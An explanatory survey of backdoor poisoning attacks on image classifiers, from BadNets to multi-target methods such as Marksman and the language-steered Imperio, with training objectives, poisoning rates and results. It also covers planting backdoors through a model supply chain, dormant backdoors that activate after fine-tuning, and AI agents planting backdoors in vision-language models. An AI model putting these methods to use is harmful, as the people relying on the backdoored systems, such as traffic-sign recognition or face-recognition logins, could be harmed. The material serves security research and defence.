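# Backdoor attacks that let an attacker choose a vision model's output at inference time

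## What a backdoor in a vision model is

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model behaves normally. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers invented backdoor poisoning for images before they extended it to other kinds of data. In most published attacks, the attacker decides before training starts which wrong output the trigger will produce, and cannot change it afterwards. Since about 2020, researchers have also built backdoors that let the attacker choose among several outputs at inference time, when the trained model is in use.

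### A traffic-sign classifier and its trigger

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Traffic signs are a convenient example because the consequences of a wrong label are obvious and there is a good public dataset. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) assembled 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 classes from about ten hours of video shot from a moving car. They held back 12,630 images for testing and kept all pictures of any one physical sign on the same side of the split, so a classifier could not score well by remembering individual signs. Convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images, beat human volunteers on this test.

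The behaviour of a network f trained on these images depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds labelled images to f, uses a loss function to measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The network learns what a stop sign looks like from the images rather than from a written rule, so its weights come to reflect whatever features predict the labels, including features that an attacker put there.

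Now suppose an attacker wants any sign with a small yellow square on it to come out as a speed limit. The speed limit is the target, t. Write x for an image, y for its correct label and T(x) for the same image with the trigger added. The attacker wants weights for which, on nearly every image,

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t.

These two equations define the basic fixed-target backdoor. The first requires the model to classify clean images correctly, so the victim is satisfied with it, and the second requires it to output the attacker's target when T is applied. T can be a sticker, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists faint patterns spread over the whole image, slight geometric warps, and natural accessories such as a pair of glasses.

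The payload is the full set of wrong behaviours that the backdoor can produce. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, take the distinction between trigger and payload from research on malware and tampered hardware, and observe that work on neural networks has concentrated on the trigger. With a single t, the payload is a single wrong answer. A fixed-target backdoor can also have a larger payload. For example, a backdoor in a digit reader might turn every triggered 3 into a 4, every 4 into a 5, and so on. That payload contains ten wrong answers, but an attacker with a picture of a 3 can only get a 4.

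Three numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, so if the model labels 950 of 1,000 triggered signs as the speed limit, the ASR is 95%. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker altered. The German dataset has about 39,200 training images, so a poisoning rate of 1% would mean altering about 390 of them.

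Counting test images that already show the target class inflates the ASR, because an accurate model with no backdoor labels them t with or without a trigger. Doan and colleagues therefore test each image only against targets other than its true label, but not every definition in the literature makes this exclusion. Clean accuracy is also hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a model of the same design trained without a backdoor.

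### BadNets, and why clean accuracy survives

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) credits *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) with the first backdoor attack in deep learning. Gu and colleagues attacked a network that finds US traffic signs and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. They added training images of stop signs with a picture about the size of a Post-it note on them, and labelled these signs "speed limit". They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the picture.

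All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and 89.3% for the one with the yellow-square backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

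With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a larger drop than the averages show. A buyer who compared the model class by class with one without a backdoor might well have noticed. Still, the overall loss of accuracy was small, even though the network had to use the same number of weights to learn an extra task that seems to contradict the original one.

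Gu and colleagues explain a backdoor by describing two networks that run side by side. One classifies signs normally, and the other only checks for the trigger. A final step outputs the attacker's target class if the second network detects the trigger, and the first network's answer otherwise. This design would lose no accuracy on clean images. The attacker cannot add a second network, because the user has specified the architecture and would see the change, but a large network can come close to the same arrangement within its existing layers. In the traffic-sign networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was present, while the other neurons responded as usual.

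The training loss on a poisoned dataset is a sum over clean images plus a sum over triggered ones. As long as clean images never contain the trigger, no image has to receive two different labels, so the two sums do not directly conflict. In their first experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used one or more bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger and checked that this corner was always dark in the original images. They ran 90 single-target attacks, one for each pair of digits, and clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points in any of them. There is still some trade-off between the two sums. When the researchers raised the proportion of poisoned digits, errors went up on clean images and down on triggered ones.

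Responding to a trigger also requires only what any classifier does, which is to recognise a feature of an image and change its answer accordingly. A user who checks the finished model on ordinary test images measures only f(x). The user can't infer anything about f(T(x)) from high accuracy on these images, because none of them contains the trigger.

### How an attacker gets in

Li and colleagues classify attackers' access by whether the victim uses a third party's dataset, training service or finished model. The attacker can do more, and the defender less, with each step in that order.

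A data-poisoning attacker can alter some training data but does not control training. A company building a sign classifier might scrape photographs from the web or download a ready-made collection, and the attacker only has to get altered pictures into that data. The company still chooses the network, runs the training and can inspect every image, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" would look like a mistake. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by changing only the picture and leaving the label correct. They also suit an attacker who can supply images but cannot control how others label them.

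A training-control attacker runs the victim model's whole training and then hands the model over, most obviously when a user outsources the training. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user sends a network design and a training set to a cloud provider, and accepts the returned weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on a private validation set. A malicious provider cannot change the architecture, but it can change the data, the labels and every training setting. *BadNets* is an attack of this kind, although it mainly used poisoned data. For some of the digit backdoors, the researchers had to adjust the training settings to bring the error down, which an attacker who only uploads pictures to the web cannot do. A high ASR from a training-control attack therefore does not show that a data-poisoning attacker could achieve the same.

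The remaining attacker changes the weights of a finished model and doesn't need access to the victim's training data. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) showed that AI agents can plant backdoors this way in vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

Models altered in this way reach victims mainly as downloads, and models from an attacker who controls training can reach them the same way. Gu and colleagues examined how this could happen in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained networks, with 39 models. An attacker could edit the wiki page to point to a different file, break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file on its way to the user. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, should expose a swap. But 22 of the entries they found gave no checksum, and for one well-known model the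 published checksum did not match the file. None of the 24 comments on that model's page mentioned the mismatch.

People who download a model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little further on their own data. This can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network that had never been backdoored scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

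Li, Wang and colleagues later built models whose backdoor has almost no effect until the victim fine-tunes them (*Dormant Backdoor*, 2026). Across five image datasets, the trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. Testing a downloaded model before fine-tuning it would have revealed almost nothing, even to someone who had the right trigger.

### Adversarial examples are a different weakness

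A classifier that nobody has tampered with can also be fooled. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found that an imperceptible but carefully computed change to an image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. In the standard illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), an altered picture of a panda looks the same to a person, but the network labels it as something else. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models".

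*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks, which change the model's parameters through training, from adversarial examples, which leave them unchanged. An attacker can also insert a backdoor without training by editing a finished model directly. A backdoor attacker therefore needs more access than one who uses adversarial examples. NIST describes backdoor poisoning as the only attack in the literature that requires control over both the training data and the inputs at test time.

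Most of a backdoor's advantage over an adversarial example is that it leaves the attacker less to do at inference time. Both can make a model output a chosen wrong class, but an adversarial example usually has to be computed separately for each image. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that one backdoor trigger can work on any input and is more robust to changes in viewpoint and lighting. The attacker can also choose the trigger, so an ordinary Post-it note can work, whereas a sticker meant to fool a sign classifier that has no backdoor needs whatever odd pattern that network happens to be vulnerable to.

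Universal adversarial perturbations resemble backdoor triggers more closely, because a single pattern works on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed one faint pattern for each of six untampered networks. Adding it to images outside the network's training data changed the predicted label on between 78% and 94% of them. The pattern v only has to satisfy f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most images x, which is a weaker condition than a backdoor's because it doesn't specify a target label. In practice, most of the errors fell on a few dominant labels, but these emerged from the algorithm and were not chosen by the researchers. A backdoor attacker chooses the label t and gets f(T(x)) = t, because the attacker has shaped f to produce it.

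Both kinds of attack end in a wrong label, so running the same altered images through a clean model helps show whether the backdoor is responsible. Gu and colleagues did this for a version of their attack that made the network assign signs to random wrong classes. The yellow square alone reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so a sticker on a sign does some harm even without a backdoor. The backdoored network's accuracy on the same kind of image was 1.3%, a gap so wide that the backdoor is clearly the cause. The comparison matters more for faint triggers optimised against the model, because part of the measured attack success rate may come from weaknesses the network would have had anyway.

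## Why one fixed target limits the attacker, and why adding targets is hard

With a fixed-target backdoor, the attacker has to guess in advance which mistake will be useful. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who tries to get past a company's face-recognition login by planting a backdoor that makes the model identify any photograph containing the trigger as Bob, an employee. If Bob leaves and the company deletes his data, the backdoor stops working, and the attacker would have to retrain the model to impersonate Alice instead. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes a building where face recognition controls the door to each manager's office. A backdoor with one target would let the attacker into only one of those offices.

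Road signs raise the same problem. Hou and colleagues imagine a stop sign that a model can misclassify as "no entry", "speed limit", "keep right" or "straight ahead", depending on the trigger. A car would presumably respond differently to each, but an attacker who has to pick one before training may not know where or when the model will be used.

### What determines the wrong label

Payloads differ mainly in what determines the wrong label once the trigger is present. The table below compares them for one stop sign and a classifier with the 43 German sign classes, assuming "stop" is not a target in the all-to-one and one-to-N cases.

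| Backdoor | What determines the wrong label | Wrong labels the attacker can choose from at inference time |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | The attacker's decision before training | 1 |
| All-to-all | The sign's true class | 1 |
| All-to-X | The group that the true class belongs to | 1 |
| Controlled untargeted | Chance, within a range fixed before training | 0 |
| One-to-N | The trigger, which can point to N targets | N |
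| Full-target | The trigger, which can point to any class | 42 |

All-to-one is the basic backdoor, with a single target t. In an all-to-all backdoor, the target depends on the input's true class, as in the digit reader that turns every 3 into a 4. Doan and colleagues write the usual rule as f(T(x)) = (y + 1) mod K, where y is the true class and K is the number of classes. When Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the attack failed on only 0.56% of triggered digits, and the same network misread 0.48% of clean ones.

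*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors as special cases of an all-to-X backdoor, which uses a single trigger. The attacker divides the K classes into X groups and gives each group its own target, so that f(T(x)) = G(y) for some mapping G with X different values. Setting X = 1 gives all-to-one, and X = K gives all-to-all.

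All-to-all and all-to-X are still fixed-target backdoors, however many targets they have, because the true class determines the output and the attacker chose the mapping before training. Papers differ on whether to call such attacks multi-target. Wang and colleagues call theirs multi-target because several classes serve as targets, while Hou and colleagues call all-to-all single-target because each image can reach only one wrong class. Hou and colleagues' usage is more informative about control, because it counts a backdoor as multi-target only if the attacker can choose among targets by choosing the trigger.

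One-to-N and full-target backdoors do offer this choice. Doan and colleagues express it by giving the trigger function a second input, the requested class c:

f(x) = y and f(T(c, x)) = c.

A backdoor is one-to-N if c can be any of N selected classes, and full-target if c can be any class. With a full-target backdoor, an attacker can make the model give a stop sign any of 42 wrong labels. Across all 43 sign classes, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 combinations of true class and wrong label, compared with 42 for all-to-one and 43 for all-to-all.

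A backdoor with many triggers is multi-target only if the triggers lead to different labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* lists backdoors with several triggers for the same label separately from those where each trigger has its own label. Hou and colleagues use spare triggers so that a defender would have to destroy all of them to protect a given target class.

### Wrong labels that nobody chooses individually

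*CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) presents a controlled untargeted backdoor, in which the attacker gives up precise control to make the attack harder to detect. Many defences look for a strong link between a trigger and one label, so the backdoor scatters triggered images across a range of classes that the attacker picks before training. The range can include every wrong class or only a few classes near the true one.

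When Wu and Zhang tested an earlier untargeted attack that only pushed triggered images away from their true class, the labels scattered little. Of 1,000 images from one class, 890 ended up in the same wrong class, probably because moving them all to the nearest alternative was the easiest way to reduce the loss. To spread the labels out, they use a loss that sums −log p(c) over the allowed wrong classes c for each triggered image, where p(c) is the network's probability for class c. Since the probabilities cannot add up to more than one, this sum is smallest when the allowed classes split the total probability equally. They also rescale the raw scores before computing the probabilities, so that training cannot keep raising the network's confidence in one label.

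On the German signs, 99.94% of triggered images received a wrong label when the range covered all classes, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.69% to 98.36%. This attack success rate (ASR) counts any wrong label as a success, so it is not comparable with the ASR of an attack that has to produce one requested label. Wu and Zhang also report a score of 98.5% for how evenly the labels spread, but their formula would give about 85% even if all the images were assigned to the same one of the 43 classes.

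### Three kinds of flexibility

Researchers can mean quite different things when they say that an attacker can flexibly control a model. The simplest meaning is that the attacker can choose a target from the wrong outputs planted during training. One-to-N and full-target backdoors allow this.

Choice of effect means the attacker can choose among different kinds of failure. A classifier allows little of this choice because it only outputs a label. An object detector, which draws boxes around things and labels them, could miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, or label a real one as something else. If a backdoor lets the attacker make the detector label a pedestrian as any of a hundred other objects, but not miss the pedestrian entirely, the attacker can choose the target but not the effect.

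Open-ended requests are requests that were not part of training. Chow, Wei and Yu (2024), in *Imperio*, built a backdoor that responds to written instructions. In a 200-class model, it produced the right target for 83.75% of instructions whose wording was absent from training. The possible answers were still the same 200 labels, so only the wording was new. The distinction between new wording and a new target is less clear for models that describe images in sentences. *MTAttack* (2025) points out that an attacker there wants a description related to some concept, and there is no fixed list of classes to choose from.

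### Planting one trigger per target

The obvious way to build a full-target backdoor is to repeat the BadNets attack once for each class, with a yellow square for "speed limit", a flower for "keep right" and so on. The part of the training loss that comes from triggered images becomes a sum over all the targets,

Σ_c Σ_x L(f(T(c, x)), c),

where L is the loss on one image. In Gu and colleagues' picture of two networks side by side, the second network now has to tell 43 triggers apart as well as detect them. That makes it a classifier in its own right, and it has to fit into the same weights as the sign classifier.

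Doan and colleagues tested this approach as a baseline for their own attack. They adapted three existing kinds of trigger (small patches, faint reflections and slight warps of the image) and gave each class its own version of each kind. The table shows their results on the German signs and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Trigger and dataset | ASR at 10% poisoning | ASR at 50% poisoning | Clean accuracy lost at 50% (points) |
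|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, signs | 37.6% | 99.3% | 5.1 |
| Reflections, signs | 80.2% | 97.7% | 8.5 |
| Warps, signs | 1.2% | 99.9% | 3.2 |
| Patches, TinyImageNet | 0.3% | 95.1% | 5.2 |
| Reflections, TinyImageNet | 13.7% | 84.3% | 15.0 |
| Warps, TinyImageNet | 37.6% | 99.9% | 3.1 |

An ASR of 0.3% is no better than chance, since guessing among 200 classes would succeed 0.5% of the time. Poisoning half of the data makes the patches work, but it lowers the model's clean accuracy by about five points from an already low 58%. An attacker slipping altered pictures into someone else's dataset also couldn't poison nearly that much of it. Other factors matter besides the number of classes. At the 10% rate, warps did much better on TinyImageNet than on the signs, although TinyImageNet has more than four times as many classes.

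Adding targets is hard partly because the attacker must divide the poisoned images among them. If the split is even, a 10% poisoning rate gives each of 200 targets 0.05% of the training set, or 50 images in every 100,000. At a 50% rate, each target gets 250. On the German signs, a 10% rate gives each of the 43 targets about 91 images.

I would expect fewer examples to mean weaker triggers, but the numbers suggest that something else is going on as well.

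On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Wang and colleagues reached an ASR of 87.8% with one white-square trigger in 0.2% of the training images. Doan and colleagues used patches in about 1% of the images for each target, five times as many, and reached 48.7% on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their networks differently, but it fits the explanation that the triggers interfere with one another. *MTAttack* reports the same problem in vision-language models, where methods designed for a single target fail to keep several triggers separate.

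One-to-N, an attack that Xue and colleagues published in 2020, is a simple example of interference. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the trigger is always a small square in the bottom right corner, and the target depends on how strongly the attacker alters the square's pixels. A pixel in an ordinary greyscale image can have 256 levels of brightness. Four targets could be about 64 levels apart, but 43 would be only about six apart, and 200 little more than one.

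Three teams have rebuilt One-to-N to compare it with attacks of their own:

- Hou and colleagues used four targets, and the ASR was 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on the German signs.
- Yin and colleagues aimed it at every class. On one of the two network designs they tried, the ASR was 60.8% on CIFAR-10 and 14.0% on the signs.
- Chow and colleagues aimed it at all 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The ASR was 3.4%, and clean accuracy collapsed from 55.7% to 14.9%.

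The exact figures may be unreliable. Hou and colleagues could not get the original code, and on CIFAR-10 the attack lowered clean accuracy by 27 points in Chow and colleagues' version but by about three in Yin and colleagues'. All three teams also had an interest in outperforming the attack. Still, the ASR falls steeply as targets are added, in every comparison where this can be checked.

Triggers that differ more from one another work better. Chow and colleagues also tested Random, an attack from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that varies both the trigger's location and its pattern. It reached an ASR of 99.93% on TinyImageNet, but clean accuracy fell by nine points, to 46.7%. Doan and colleagues got an ASR of only 0.3% with patches at nominally the same 10% poisoning rate. One possible reason for the difference is that Chow and colleagues' own attack draws new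 targets for the triggered images in every batch, which exposes the network to far more combinations than a fixed poisoned dataset would. If they trained Random in the same way, the two poisoning rates are not equivalent.

More recent attacks show that one trigger per class can work. Yin and colleagues assigned each class its own region and colour channel of the image, and altered 3% of the German signs, or about 27 images per target. The ASR was above 99%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) targeted all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes at once. They report an ASR of up to 91.3% with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, or 1.6 altered images per class for every million training images. The earlier attacks therefore scaled poorly in large part because of how their designers chose the triggers, and poor scaling is avoidable even with many targets.

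### Several targets with a single trigger

Extra targets make a backdoor harder to learn even when there is only one trigger to recognise. Wang and colleagues measured this for a data-poisoning attacker on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Raising the poisoning rate to 0.5% increased the ASR with ten targets to 75.9%.

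An all-to-one attack depends only on the trigger, whatever else is in the image, but an all-to-X attack also requires the network to identify the image's group, because each group has its own target. The attack is therefore likely to fail on any image the network would misclassify without the trigger. This also explains why small patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole image, which obscure the features needed to identify the true class.

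Earlier all-to-X attacks assigned targets at random or used the next-class rule. Wang and colleagues looked for a mapping that would be easier to learn. They train a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's, and average its internal features over all the images of each class. This gives each class i a position P_i, and the distance between two classes is d(i, j) = ‖P_i − P_j‖. They put classes that are close together into the same group, and then choose the targets that maximise the total distance between the classes and their targets,

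Σ_C Σ_(i in C) d(i, G(C)),

where C runs over the groups and G(C) is the target of group C.

Grouping similar classes helps because the network can separate cats and dogs from everything else with a simpler boundary than it would need to separate a group of dogs and trucks. Choosing a target unlike the source classes helps because their features overlap less. With five targets on CIFAR-10, the method mapped all four kinds of vehicle to "dog", cats and dogs to "truck", birds and deer to "automobile", frogs to "airplane" and horses to "frog".

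This mapping raised the ASR with five targets from 50.7% to 73.0% at the 0.2% poisoning rate, recovering 22 of the 37 points lost by going from one target to five. Most of the benefit seems to come from the grouping. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ASR with twenty targets fell by 23.8 points without the grouping and by 0.8 without the distant targets. Grouping is impossible when there are as many targets as classes, and in that case the average gain on CIFAR-10 was 5.8 points. The evidence that distance matters by itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between distance and ASR, but they say it is not statistically significant.

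The method does not require knowledge of the victim's network, since surrogates with other designs gave ASRs within 3.3 points of the original. However, it gives the attacker less control over the outcome, because the positions of the classes determine which wrong label each one gets. An attacker who wants stop signs classified as a particular speed limit might get a different label. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the important pairs first and optimising the rest, but leave that for future work.

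## Trigger generators that take the target as an input

An attacker can train a neural network, called a trigger generator, to produce the trigger patterns instead of choosing one for every class by hand. The generator takes the target label as an input and outputs a small change to the image. The attacker trains the victim model to give the target label whenever an image contains the corresponding change, then hands over the victim model and keeps the generator. To make the model classify a stop sign as "keep right", the attacker enters "keep right" into the generator, adds the output to the image and submits it to the model.

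A generator also lets the triggers and the victim model adapt to each other, whereas with fixed triggers such as squares and flowers, only the model can change. If the model confuses the patterns for two classes, training can change the patterns until they are easier to tell apart.

### BaN and cBaN

The earliest attacks of this kind are BaN and cBaN, from *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. BaN (Backdoor Generating Network) turns a list of random numbers into a small square patch, which the attacker pastes onto training images. The backdoor loss measures how far the victim model's outputs on these images are from the target. Training adjusts the generator to reduce this loss, and the victim model to reduce this loss plus its ordinary loss on clean images. The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator competes with a second network that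 tries to detect its output. In BaN, the second network is the victim model, and the two improve together instead of competing.

BaN's generator doesn't receive the target, so an attacker who wants several targets has to encode them in the patch's position. Each class gets its own region of the image, and the same pattern could trigger "cat" in one region and "ship" in another. cBaN, the conditional version, adds the target as a second input, encoded as a one-hot vector (a list with one entry per class, 1 for the target and 0 for the rest). The pattern can then determine the label by itself, so patches for different classes can appear in the same place. The generator still receives random numbers too, so the attacker can make many different patches for one target.

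Both attacks had an ASR close to 100% for every class on three small problems: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces sorted into eight classes. With cBaN, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.0%, compared with 92.4% without a backdoor.

None of these datasets has more than ten classes. When Chow and colleagues tested BaN and cBaN with all 200 classes of TinyImageNet as targets, both had an ASR of 72.0%, so giving the generator the target made no measurable difference there. Clean accuracy fell by more than eight points from 55.7%. The Random attack, which has no generator, had a much higher ASR in the same comparison, so a learned pattern isn't necessarily better. Chow and colleagues rebuilt BaN and cBaN from the published description, though, and the original code might have done better.

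### Marksman

Doan and colleagues call their attack Marksman. It aims at the full-target condition, f(T(c, x)) = c for every class c, with a trigger function of the form

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with |g(c, x)| ≤ ε at every pixel.

Here g is the generator and ε limits how much any pixel value can change. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.05. If black is 0 and white is 1, that is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The altered pictures look the same as the originals.

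Even small changes allow many different patterns. A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 values, and g can raise or lower each one. One-to-N, by comparison, distinguished its targets only by the brightness of one square in the corner.

The generator takes the image as well as the class, so the trigger for "keep right" differs from one picture of a stop sign to the next. Earlier attacks, including LIRA from the same group, also trained generators that adapt the trigger to the image, but their target was fixed in advance. Marksman's main change is to make the target class c an input.

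Training has to balance two goals, which appear as two sums in the victim model's loss:

Σ L(f(x), y) + α Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c).

The first sum covers clean images and the second covers triggered ones, with c drawn at random from the wrong classes. The number α sets the balance between them. Doan and colleagues report that lower values of α reduced clean accuracy and that the ASR was zero at α = 1. This formula implies the reverse, so in their experiments α probably weighted the first sum and 1 − α the second.

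The generator has a loss of its own:

Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c) − β‖g(c, x)‖.

Its first term is the same backdoor loss. The second term rewards larger changes, up to the limit ε, to stop the generator from settling on tiny triggers confined to a few pixels. This term may not matter much, because neither the ASR nor clean accuracy was very sensitive to β.

The best trigger and the best model depend on each other, so Doan and colleagues update the two networks in turn. They update the generator much less often than the victim model, because training converges very slowly if the triggers keep changing while the model is still learning to recognise them.

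These are the results at a 10% poisoning rate:

| Dataset | Classes | ASR | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 0.5 |
| German signs | 43 | 99.7% | 97.9% | 1.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 99.9% | 57.5% | 0.4 |

Pairing every German traffic sign test image with every wrong label gives 530,460 combinations, so an ASR of 99.7% means roughly 1,600 failures. On the two ten-class datasets, the ASR was at least 99.7% for every target class, not just on average. The baselines with one trigger per class all had much lower ASRs at this poisoning rate.

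However, the poisoning rate understates how many images the attacker alters over the course of training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* that Marksman's attacker keeps picking new images to alter. At a 10% rate, each image has a 10% chance of carrying a trigger on each pass through the data. After 100 passes, the chance that the model has seen only the clean version of an image is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The model therefore learns from both clean and triggered versions of nearly every image.

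Chow and colleagues ran Marksman's published code on TinyImageNet and got an ASR of 100%, while clean accuracy fell from 55.7% to 53.9%. In their run on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model was 1.1 points more accurate on clean images than the model without a backdoor. A backdoor is unlikely to improve a classifier, so differences of about a point are probably variation between training runs.

### Imperio: requests in ordinary language

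Imperio, the attack by Chow and colleagues, replaces the class number with a written request. If r is the request, the trigger function is

T(x, r) = x + ε tanh(G(M(r))),

apart from a last step that keeps the pixel values within the valid range. M is a language model and G is the trigger generator. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε, which is again 0.05.

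The attacker uses the language model only as a feature extractor, feeding it the request and reading its internal state as a long list of numbers rather than having it write text. Requests with similar meanings tend to give similar lists, and the generator turns each list into a pattern the size of the image. By default, Chow and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta.

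Unlike Marksman's generator, Imperio's doesn't take the image as input. Each request produces one pattern that works on any image, so the attacker can store and reuse it without running the language model again.

Connecting a language model to a generator is not enough to make the attack work on new requests. Chow and colleagues first trained a version using only the original class names as requests. It learned those almost perfectly, but when they described the same classes in other words, the ASR was 9.6%. This happened because the language model can output quite different lists of numbers for "jet", "aircraft" and "aviation machine", even though all three describe the CIFAR-10 class "airplane". A victim model trained only on "airplane" was never trained on the triggers generated from those other lists.

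They made two changes. During training, they used several descriptions of each class, written by GPT-4, and picked one at random for each triggered image. The generator learned to produce similar but not identical triggers for descriptions of the same class, and the victim model learned to give the same label to all of them. They also placed each request inside a longer prompt that lists the victim model's classes and instructs the language model to recommend an output. Without this list, the language model would have no information about which outputs are possible.

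The test of new wordings used ten more descriptions of each class, written by GPT-4, for a total of 2,000 for TinyImageNet. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on that dataset with and without each change.

| Version | Known requests | Unseen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 99.92% | 9.60% |
| With the list of classes | 99.97% | 12.46% |
| With varied wordings | 99.80% | 69.07% |
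| With both (Imperio) | 99.83% | 83.75% |

Most of the improvement comes from the varied wordings. The list of classes adds only about three points by itself, but almost 15 when the wordings also vary. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the full version reached 98.57% on unseen requests. Clean accuracy on TinyImageNet was 54.4%, 1.3 points below that of a model without a backdoor.

The 83.75% figure is an average over classes, and some were much harder to reach than others. It may also be lower for requests from real people, because GPT-4 wrote both the training and test descriptions and was instructed to make each one precise enough for a reader to recognise the class easily.

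The choice of language model matters much more for unseen requests than for known ones. With BERT, a much smaller and older model, the ASR on TinyImageNet was still 99.79% for known requests but only 41.83% for unseen ones. On unseen requests, the similar RoBERTa reached 57.32%, and the smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 80.84%. Chow and colleagues credit recent progress in language models for the difference. That is probably part of the reason, but BERT and RoBERTa also received the request without the list of classes, because they can take in only short texts. The larger Llama 2 scored 69.07% without the list, which suggests that about 15 of the 42 points separating it from BERT come from the list.

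### A school bus as anything but a vehicle

Chow and colleagues also tried requests that don't name a target. In one example, the backdoored model correctly labels a photograph as a school bus, and the attacker's request is "Classify it as anything but vehicles". The attack places this sentence after the list of 200 classes, runs the language model, and passes its internal state to the generator. The generator outputs a faint pattern, the attacker adds it to the photograph, and the backdoored model labels the result "cauliflower".

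Training did not cover this case directly. Every training request described one class, and no rule in the system defines which classes are vehicles. Presumably the list and the instruction to recommend an output put the language model in a state similar to the one produced by a request describing a cauliflower, and the generator responds accordingly.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the 200 classes are not vehicles and a random wrong label would usually have satisfied the request. Three requests made with a picture of a cannon are more convincing. "Any house pet" produced "labrador retriever", "any house pet but no dogs" produced "guinea pig", and "any cat" produced "tabby cat". Few labels would satisfy any of these requests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But these are individual examples, with no success rate for requests of this type. Chow and colleagues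 also acknowledge that Imperio inherits language models' weaknesses, including trouble with negation, which both "anything but vehicles" and "no dogs" depend on.

A vague request also gives the attacker less control than a precise one. An attacker who asks for anything except a vehicle avoids the vehicle labels but doesn't choose which other label the model outputs.

An attacker could get much the same convenience more simply by using a separate program to translate the request into a class, then using Marksman to generate a trigger for that class. Chow and colleagues consider a similar design that uses one learned trigger per class instead of Marksman. Its ASR was almost perfect, but clean accuracy on TinyImageNet fell to 43.0%. Marksman lost less than two points of clean accuracy in their tests, so clean accuracy is not a strong reason to prefer Imperio over Marksman with a translator.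 Their better argument for Imperio is that learning from varied wordings makes the backdoor harder to remove.

### What planting adds to an adversarial generator

Researchers have also used the formula x + g(c, x) to make adversarial examples, training the generator g against models that nobody had tampered with. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes two such generators that came before Marksman, MAN (2019) and GAP++ (2020). *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) introduces a third, C-GSP, which takes an image and a target class and outputs a small change meant to push ordinary pretrained classifiers towards that class.

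This line of work has also moved from class numbers to text, as *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts. C-GSP used a one-hot vector, like cBaN. The generator in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) instead encodes the target with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. *Dual-Flow* (2025) also uses CLIP, encoding the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. These methods encode only class names, not free-form requests, but they show that a generator steered by text doesn't need a backdoor.

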